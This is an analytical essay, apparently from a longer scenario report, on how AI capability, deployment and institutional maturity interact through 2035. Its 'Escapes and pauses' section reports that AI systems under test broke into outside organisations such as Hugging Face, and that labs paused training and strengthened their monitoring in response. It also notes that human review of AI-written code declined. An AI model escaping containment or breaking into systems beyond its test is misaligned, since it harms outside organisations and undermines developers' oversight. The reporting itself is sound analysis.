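Several organisations have published scales for how well a firm governs its agents. One comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, and appeared in June 2026 in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes its four levels of governance:

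| Level | Name | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware and ad hoc | No recognition that agents bring new risks, informal oversight, hardly any logs |
| 1 | Experimentation without guardrails | Pilots under general AI policies, no set limits on autonomy, unclear accountability |
| 2 | Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | A named owner, a person in every high-impact decision, logs, periodic monitoring |
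| 3 | Integrated, continuous oversight | Live monitoring, off switches, rules that software enforces automatically |

OWASP crosses these levels with six types of deployment. These range from "shadow AI", which staff use without the organisation's knowledge, through assistants built into bought software, to agents that a firm builds itself. The firm identifies each agent's type and checks whether the firm's governance is good enough for it. If it isn't, the firm can add controls or remove some of the agent's permissions.

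The wholesaler would probably be at level 2 if the finance director was responsible for the agent, a clerk approved every large payment and someone read the logs each quarter. Level 2 could be enough for an assistant that drafts emails but too little for an agent that moves money. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the OWASP report, thinks most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. The grid would make no sense if governance automatically kept up with deployment. Neither of its axes measures capability.

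There is little evidence that higher levels on such scales lead to better results. Naik and colleagues found that maturity models for organisations that use agents rest on self-assessment, surveys, interviews or simulation. The most impressive numbers come from a simulation in Acharya's *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (2026), which uses a model with five levels across 12 areas of governance. Over 750 runs, simulated organisations at the top two levels had 96% fewer risk incidents than those at the lowest. Anyone building such a simulation has to assume how much good governance reduces incidents, so the result mostly reflects that assumption.

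Woerner's data come from real companies but cover AI in general. In a 2025 survey of 152 enterprises, those at the lowest of four stages of AI maturity had growth 26.5 percentage points below their industry average, while those at the highest stage were 13.9 points above it. But the researchers assigned the stages by how effective each enterprise said its AI was at improving operations, customer experience and work with partners. Firms that are doing well will tend to call their AI effective, regardless of their governance. The lowest stage also contained only about 20 enterprises.

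*The CASE Framework* (2026) raises the more basic objection that maturity models of this kind measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a firm has adopted them, but not whether they are the right activities. A firm could hold a monthly meeting about its agents, score well and still let them release payments unchecked. For now, a scenario author can use a scale like OWASP's to describe a firm, but has no good basis for inferring the firm's accident rate from its maturity level.

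### Firms' use of AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026. By July 2026 it was about 22%, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At the recent pace, Epoch AI's capability index would have risen about nine points over the same eight months, and time horizons would have doubled twice.

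Older figures from the survey aren't comparable with newer ones because, until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The newer wording also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails. Poleg, who charts the series, warns against reading the jump between the two wordings as growth.

Firms' plans have predicted their use of AI rather well. At the start of the period, they expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and it did at about that time. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports a similar match in early 2025, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months and roughly that share did by the end of June. The firms couldn't have known which models would come out in the meantime. This is some evidence that adoption follows their internal timetables, although they may have correctly expected steady progress in AI.

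The share of firms using AI also depends on how researchers count. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting firms by number of employees raises it from 18% to 32%, and it reaches 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of the gap between 32% and 41% is probably shadow AI, which is use that employers haven't approved. Use was also fairly narrow, with 57% of adopting firms using AI in three or fewer business functions. None of these figures measure how much an agent may do without approval.

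*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit also stayed at 37%.

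The 37% covers organisations of every size, so it doesn't show that the large ones gained nothing from their agents. It measures how many firms saw an effect, not how big the effect was. A firm that began scaling in early 2026 also might not see any effect on profit until 2027. Still, it is striking that more firms haven't seen higher profits when 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive.

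McKinsey's explanation is that few firms have reorganised their work. Nearly three-quarters of its "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of profit to AI, say they have fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites similar results from a Deloitte survey of 3,235 directors and executives, in which 84% of companies had yet to redesign roles around AI and only 21% had mature governance for agents. But McKinsey's sample included only 92 high performers, and respondents who are enthusiastic about AI may overstate both the profit and the redesign. Profitable firms can also better afford to reorganise, and McKinsey has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells advice on reorganising.

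### More code than finished software

Software development offers better data, because code repositories record most of what developers do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used GitHub data and AI-use records for more than 100,000 developers to compare those who took up an AI tool with similar developers who had not. Commits, the changes that developers save to a project, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by a cumulative 180% once they had autonomous agents too. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

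Better tools clearly increased the amount of code, so capability did matter. To explain why so little of it reached users, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not very easily. A standard formula shows what that implies. Let A be the coding that AI speeds up and H the work people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. If both start at 1 and matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then

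output = (½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited A, output would rise by only 26%. But if the firm also reorganised so that people did their part 30% faster, the same 180% rise in A would come with a 59% rise in output. In this example, once the tools are as good as today's, nearly all further gains have to come from the human part of the work.

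The 180% rise in commits may overstate how much agents increase the amount of code written. Developers may adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which matching can't fully correct for, and an agent may split the same work into more commits. Still, Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately and total use didn't rise. Total use is a demanding test, though, because people have limited time for apps, however good the apps are.

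The bottleneck is visible inside a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had set a target of doubling output with AI. The share of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI took about 22% longer from start to finish but needed no more rounds of review, which suggests that they were mostly waiting for reviewers. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

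This institutional change was quick, but it is hard to say whether it was an improvement. The firm redesigned its process successfully if AI review catches as many errors as people did; otherwise, its controls weakened even as its tools improved. The study covers one company under an unusual target, and it measures the fall in human review by comparing before and after, so other changes at the firm could have contributed.

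*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds less review where there are more signs of automation. People consistently reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, while the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, review fell below 30%. But only about half of that group's changes were reviewed in early 2024, before agents like theirs were in use, so these developers were already lightly supervised.

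### The comparison with electricity

Economists often explain delays like these by comparing AI with electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David noted that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first central power stations. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. At first, many factories replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

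Owners waited to replace working steam plants because the plants were already paid for, and scrapping them early would have cost more than it saved. By analogy, AI may change work fastest in new firms that have no old processes to protect. The British "Transformation Economy" scenario relies on competition from such firms.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999), the economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison of computers with electricity, partly because the price of computing had fallen much faster than the price of electricity ever did. The price of AI has also fallen much faster. AI reaches firms over an internet connection they already have, whereas factories had to wait for power stations and wires. Agents can also help firms reorganize, as electric motors could not, by documenting a process, suggesting a better one and writing much of the software for it.

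These objections make a forty-year delay unlikely. They have less force against David's explanation of the delay, that firms first fit a new technology into old routines and get most of the benefit only after changing those routines. The McKinsey figures look much like that early stage. But electricity is only one example, and a scenario based on smartphones would have a much faster timetable.

### Legal timetables

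Legal timetables depend even less on test scores than work processes do. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were originally due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The duties will therefore start at least six and a half years after the proposal, and lawmakers postponed them during a period of rapid progress in AI.

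New York and Illinois have set dates for AI regulation that no benchmark result would bring forward. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Illinois, audits start in 2028.

Laws with fixed dates matter in a scenario, but they are less uncertain than how strictly regulators will enforce them and what legislatures will do next. The European delay shows that politicians can also move a date after it has become law. A serious accident could bring the next one forward. More capable agents can cause worse accidents, so regulation isn't causally independent of capability, but the effect passes through events and elections, which could turn out very differently at the same level of capability.

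### Where change has been fast

Some uses of AI have spread much faster than this would suggest. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in about a year and a half. Around a third of new software functions in the United States involved AI by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which bases its estimate on about 30 million Python contributions by 160,000 developers. AI reached that share of new code in a few years, whereas electric motors took 37 years from the first power stations to supply half of factory power.

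In both cases, people could start on their own, as the doctors who consulted ChatGPT did. So not everything institutional is slow. The company that He and colleagues studied also changed its review process during the study, once management wanted more output.

Users of similar tools still get very different results. Utrecht University reports that less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. The United States led other countries in the share of code written with AI, though its lead was shrinking. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that about a fifth of the smallest American firms use AI, compared with more than a third of the largest, although nearly all of them can buy the same models. Some of these differences come from the type of work rather than the organisation's maturity, since a small roofing firm has less use for a language model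 than a bank does. But the differences are too large for capability alone to determine what firms get out of AI.

### Which parts can vary until 2030

Law, liability, certification and insurance look the most independent of capability over the next four years. People outside the AI industry control them, they take years to change, and they could plausibly develop differently with the same models. An institution that takes eight years to adjust would complete only about two-fifths of the adjustment by 2030. Even if capability jumped in 2027, few countries would have settled case law on agents' mistakes by 2030, unless a legislature acted unusually fast.

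How much firms redesign their work processes is partly independent of capability growth. Better agents give firms more reason to reorganise and make reorganising cheaper, but managers with identical tools have already made very different choices. Competition will probably narrow those differences in industries such as software, where new firms can grow quickly, and much less in hospitals and public agencies.

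Basic skill with agents and everyday use of them mostly follow capability, usually within months. A scenario in which agents are excellent in 2030 but office workers have hardly tried them would need a special reason, such as a ban or very high prices. The skill of supervising agents is different because people learn it partly by doing the work themselves, and they may get less practice as agents take over more of it.

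Public trust is the hardest part of institutional maturity to classify. It depends on what agents do to people or to those they know, not on benchmark scores, which most people never see. A scenario author could reasonably vary it at any level of capability, as long as the scenario includes the events that raised or lowered it.

A single score for institutional maturity would therefore hide too much. Scenario sets would do better with an axis for formal institutions, from unsettled liability and no insurance to certified agents with affordable cover, and could let everyday use follow the capability path. Two scenarios for 2030 could have the wholesaler running the same model. In one, its clerks might use agents all day while its insurer refuses to cover any payment that a person hasn't signed. In the other, the insurer might give a discount for a certified agent that pays suppliers by itself.

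## How deployment and capability affect each other

An insurer that refuses to cover unsigned payments slows adoption at one firm. If most insurers did the same, capability would probably grow more slowly too, because firms pay laboratories for the work their agents do, and laboratories spend much of that money on computing power. Deployment also affects capability in several other ways, some of which work much faster than an insurance market.

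| Link | Effect | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments buy computing power | Raises capability | One to several years |
| Customers' agents take up chips | Slows research | None |
| Laboratories use AI in their own research | Raises capability | Weeks to months |
| AI does integration work | Raises engineering maturity | Weeks to months |
| AI finds flaws in old software | Lowers engineering maturity at first | Days to weeks |
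| Agents escape containment and laboratories pause | Slows capability | Days to months |
| Governments limit training | Slows capability | Years |

The delays are rough judgements. Revenue from deployed systems and their use in research can make capability and deployment grow quickly together or stagnate together, while pauses after accidents slow both.

### Customers' money

Anthropic's accounts show the financial link between deployment and capability most clearly, because the company published them before its stock-market listing in November 2026. The annual and first-half 2026 figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and the third-quarter figures from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). US rules require an audit of the full-year accounts in a listing prospectus,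 but not of part-year figures.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | Yes |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | No |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | No |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion, or 55% of its revenue from customers, on computing power and infrastructure, the main input both for developing better models and for running existing ones.

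New investors, as well as customers, help to fund Anthropic's spending. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* gives its annualised revenue at the end of October as $81 billion, an unaudited figure that scales recent sales up to a full year. The next year's payments would take 86% of that. The listing and a private share sale together raised $107.3 billion.

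Some of this money also circulates between Anthropic and its shareholders. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* points out that Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and are among its largest shareholders. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, so it would not immediately lose access to the chips if customer demand fell. A credit squeeze might reduce its access sooner, because some of its suppliers rely on debt to build data centres, as Anthropic warned investors.

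Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the rise came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and Todd asks whether it can keep up that pace. In October its annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, a pace of about fivefold a year. One month is thin evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic may not sustain tenfold growth.

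Customers' use of AI can slow research before it speeds it up, because chips that are serving customers can't train new models at the same time. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this choice between training models and running them. It also includes the high cost of expanding computing capacity quickly. If new data centres take two years to build, revenue from a surge of customers in 2027 would pay for chips that arrive in 2029, so a scenario set in 2028 would include the chip shortage but not the added capacity.

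### AI in AI research

Laboratories can use their own models before customers do. By Anthropic's own automation index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean faster research, since an agent could lead many small projects while the important ones wait for people.

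In a public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

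METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, according to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for other doubts, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. This makes Anthropic's denial of a doubling look weak, although the range includes many values below two.

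METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, so money from deployment has sustained progress but does not explain the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI.

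This acceleration is hard to see in Epoch AI's index of released models, which has risen at a steady pace since 2024. One reason is that METR also counted models Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October. Scenario authors who track only public models may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it starts.

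Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because they relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. This willingness to criticise Anthropic makes METR's judgement more credible, but it does not replace access to the data.

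The index is limited to tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Staff gave a far higher estimate in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Both figures could still be roughly right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

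A doubling could also be a one-time increase to a faster, steady rate. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a major one in the next 12 months but has little confidence in that finding. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems less than a year from developing their successors without people. That seems too quick, because Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, and an average over one year can't show how much stronger the feedback loop gets once AI starts to work alone.

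### Integration work and old software

AI can also do some of the work that slows its own deployment. For example, AI ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Connecting an agent to a wholesaler's stock system takes similar skills, but it may be harder to specify. A port has an unusually clear target because the old program shows what the new one has to do, while nobody may remember what many of the codes in the stock system mean.

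The same skills can make existing software less dependable for a while. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal National Security Agency network within days of one another. *‘It’s not fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed organisations that were patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI had found many of the flaws that technical staff were rushing to fix, and that some of the patches caused outages.

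Some experts doubt that this explains six failures in a week, and one at Stanford could not rule out a common cause. If the official account is right, better AI lowered engineering maturity at organisations whose own agents had done nothing wrong. The effect should reverse once the patches work, so better AI could lower engineering maturity in a scenario set in the month of the outages and raise it in one set five years later.

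### Escapes and pauses

Capability can also outgrow the controls inside the laboratories. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases of 2026. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had got into three companies in May. These systems were being tested and had reached outside organisations that were not supposed to be part of the tests.

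The companies responded by delaying some of their training:

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training of its strongest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
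| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Its two pauses took up 25 of the 92 days from July to September. If a company lost that share of its training time every quarter, and progress fell in proportion, a gain of 14 index points a year would drop to about 10. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because smaller training runs continued during the first pause. Accidents on the scale of those in 2026 could therefore slow capability growth but not cause a plateau.

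*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. He may well be right for the company. At the usual pace of progress on Epoch AI's scale, though, six weeks adds about 1.6 points to the top score, and a rival's model can raise that score in the meantime.

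Stronger controls also take computing power to run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power those models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If OpenAI's total computing power grew fourfold a year, as the computing power for leading training runs has, it would grow enough to cover the monitoring in about seven weeks.

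The pauses have also improved the controls. During the second one, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes. An escape can therefore lead to improvements in engineering maturity that last much longer than the few weeks in which it slows capability growth.

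Pauses in releasing AI models may delay customers more than researchers. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research. A two-week wait slows the researchers little because they can keep using the previous model. A wholesaler could wait much longer for the same new model. Adoption would then fall further behind capability, even though neither the wholesaler nor its insurer had become more cautious.

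All of these measures were voluntary, and the pressure to drop them is strong. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that using AI to speed up its research may make its models advance faster than its safety work, but investors still bought the shares. By contrast, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that OpenAI's chief executive said publicly that his company had delayed its own listing to deal with safety concerns. Such a delay could also weaken the financial link between deployment and capability.

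### When governments set the capability path

Governments could slow capability growth far more than any pause so far has. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down. According to the announcement of the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Under the deal, called Plan A, it arrives in 2040.

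They present Plan A as a recommendation and don't expect governments to adopt it. What follows once governments have adopted it is meant as a prediction. The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years.
- No company will have much of a lead, and none will slow down alone to reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- People would lose control of such systems if the race continued, or a tiny group would end up controlling everyone else.
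- The two governments can check each other's research and computing power well enough to notice cheating.

Anthropic's delay in November is weak evidence against the second assumption, since the company slowed down alone and no incident forced it to. But the delay lasted six weeks, about 1% of the ten years in Plan A, and Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

The politics are the weakest part of Plan A. One reader, Csaba Tóth, objects that the scenario needs American leaders to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. He doubts that most politicians connect the two. He also asks why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies. He thinks this would be popular, and cites Prohibition as proof that America can adopt drastic policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* concedes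 that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally. It defends the plan as a floor against which readers can compare other proposals.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, a first step towards something like Plan A, but Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An agreement in 2029 would have to take effect within about a year to prevent superintelligence in 2030, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk systems will have taken more than six years to take effect.

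A limit on large data centres might also fail if a small laboratory found a much more efficient way to train AI, because it would not need many chips. The plan does include measures to slow research on algorithms, but a government can monitor chips more easily than research.

Plan A separates capability from deployment more sharply than any other scenario discussed here. Governments hold back the most capable systems for a decade, yet a footnote has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. This figure may be wildly optimistic, but it shows that Plan A projects that AI well short of superintelligence will transform the economy once institutions are in place.

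### Twelve combinations

A small set of scenarios can show which futures the links between deployment and capability rule out. The set has three capability paths from the end of 2026: a plateau, a continuation of the current trend, and an acceleration in which the pace keeps rising. Engineering maturity and institutional maturity both start low. Engineering maturity is high if most agents that do important work have strong controls and finish ordinary tasks reliably. Institutional maturity is high if the law has settled who pays for agents' mistakes, and firms can buy certification and insurance.

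Suppose that engineering adjusts with a delay of two years and institutions with a delay of eight, and that "high" means at least 60% of the way to full maturity. In the adjustment model, engineering is 63% of the way there by the end of 2028 and institutions are 22%, so only engineering counts as high. By the end of 2035 they have reached 99% and 68%, so both do. These illustrative numbers show only which levels can be reached by each date. Whether those levels last depends on the links between deployment and capability.

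In the table, a combination is stable if it could exist at the stated date and would probably last another three years. It is short-lived if it could exist then but would probably change within three years, and incoherent if there is no believable way for it to arise by that date.

| Capability | Engineering | Institutions | End of 2028 | End of 2035 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Low | Low | Stable | Stable | Poor agents earn little, so nobody pays for better models or better controls |
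| Plateau | High | Low | Stable | Short-lived | Engineers improve agents built on fixed models, and courts and insurers catch up later |
| Plateau | Low | High | Incoherent | Short-lived | Law takes too long for 2028; later, claims force insurers to demand controls or withdraw |
| Plateau | High | High | Incoherent | Stable | Law takes too long for 2028; later, it lasts if a technical limit or a treaty holds capability down |
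| Continuation | Low | Low | Short-lived | Incoherent | Accidents get worse until firms add controls or laboratories slow down |
| Continuation | High | Low | Stable | Short-lived | Software improves faster than law, but years of disputes force decisions |
| Continuation | Low | High | Incoherent | Incoherent | Law takes too long for 2028; later, no insurer keeps covering powerful agents with crude controls |
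| Continuation | High | High | Incoherent | Stable | Law takes too long for 2028; later, wide use pays for research and mature controls limit accidents |
| Acceleration | Low | Low | Short-lived | Incoherent | Laboratories need no outside customers at first, but escapes soon stop the acceleration or people lose control |
| Acceleration | High | Low | Short-lived | Incoherent | Agents help build controls, but very capable AI soon changes institutions or the law stops it |
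| Acceleration | Low | High | Incoherent | Incoherent | Institutions that worked would not let laboratories continue with weak controls |
| Acceleration | High | High | Incoherent | Short-lived | Law takes too long for 2028; later, institutions have to slow capability or fall behind it |

Nine of the twelve verdicts differ between 2028 and 2035. Every combination with mature institutions is out of reach in 2028, but two are stable by 2035. Weak institutions become harder to sustain over the same period. Only the first row is stable at both dates, because its causes reinforce one another.

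The 2028 verdicts don't depend much on the exact delay, because institutions would have to adjust in about two years, instead of eight, to be mature by then. The 2035 verdicts are more sensitive to it. If the delay were longer than about ten years, institutions would still fall short of the 60% mark, and the two stable combinations with mature institutions would disappear.

Continuation until 2035 also needs a source of funding. Nine more years of growth at the past rate of 2.8-fold a year would multiply the cost of training leading models by about 10,000, which no plausible growth in revenue could cover. The scenario works only if progress becomes much cheaper, most likely because AI does more of the research. This makes the scenario awkward, because AI would have to help research enough to make up for the missing money without accelerating progress.

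The published scenario sets omit several of the combinations that have not been ruled out. No British scenario has a plateau in the strict sense. The OECD describes a stall in which developers turn existing models into better agents, which resembles the second row, but its scenarios have no axis for law or insurance. Neither set includes a plateau with mature engineering and institutions, partly because both end in 2030.

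The more serious omission is a scenario in which capability growth continues with good engineering but weak institutions. This could lead to capable AI with low adoption, a future missing from the British set. The World Economic Forum's grid varies workers' skills but not the law. Yet software firms are already moving toward this scenario, and other industries could follow by 2028.
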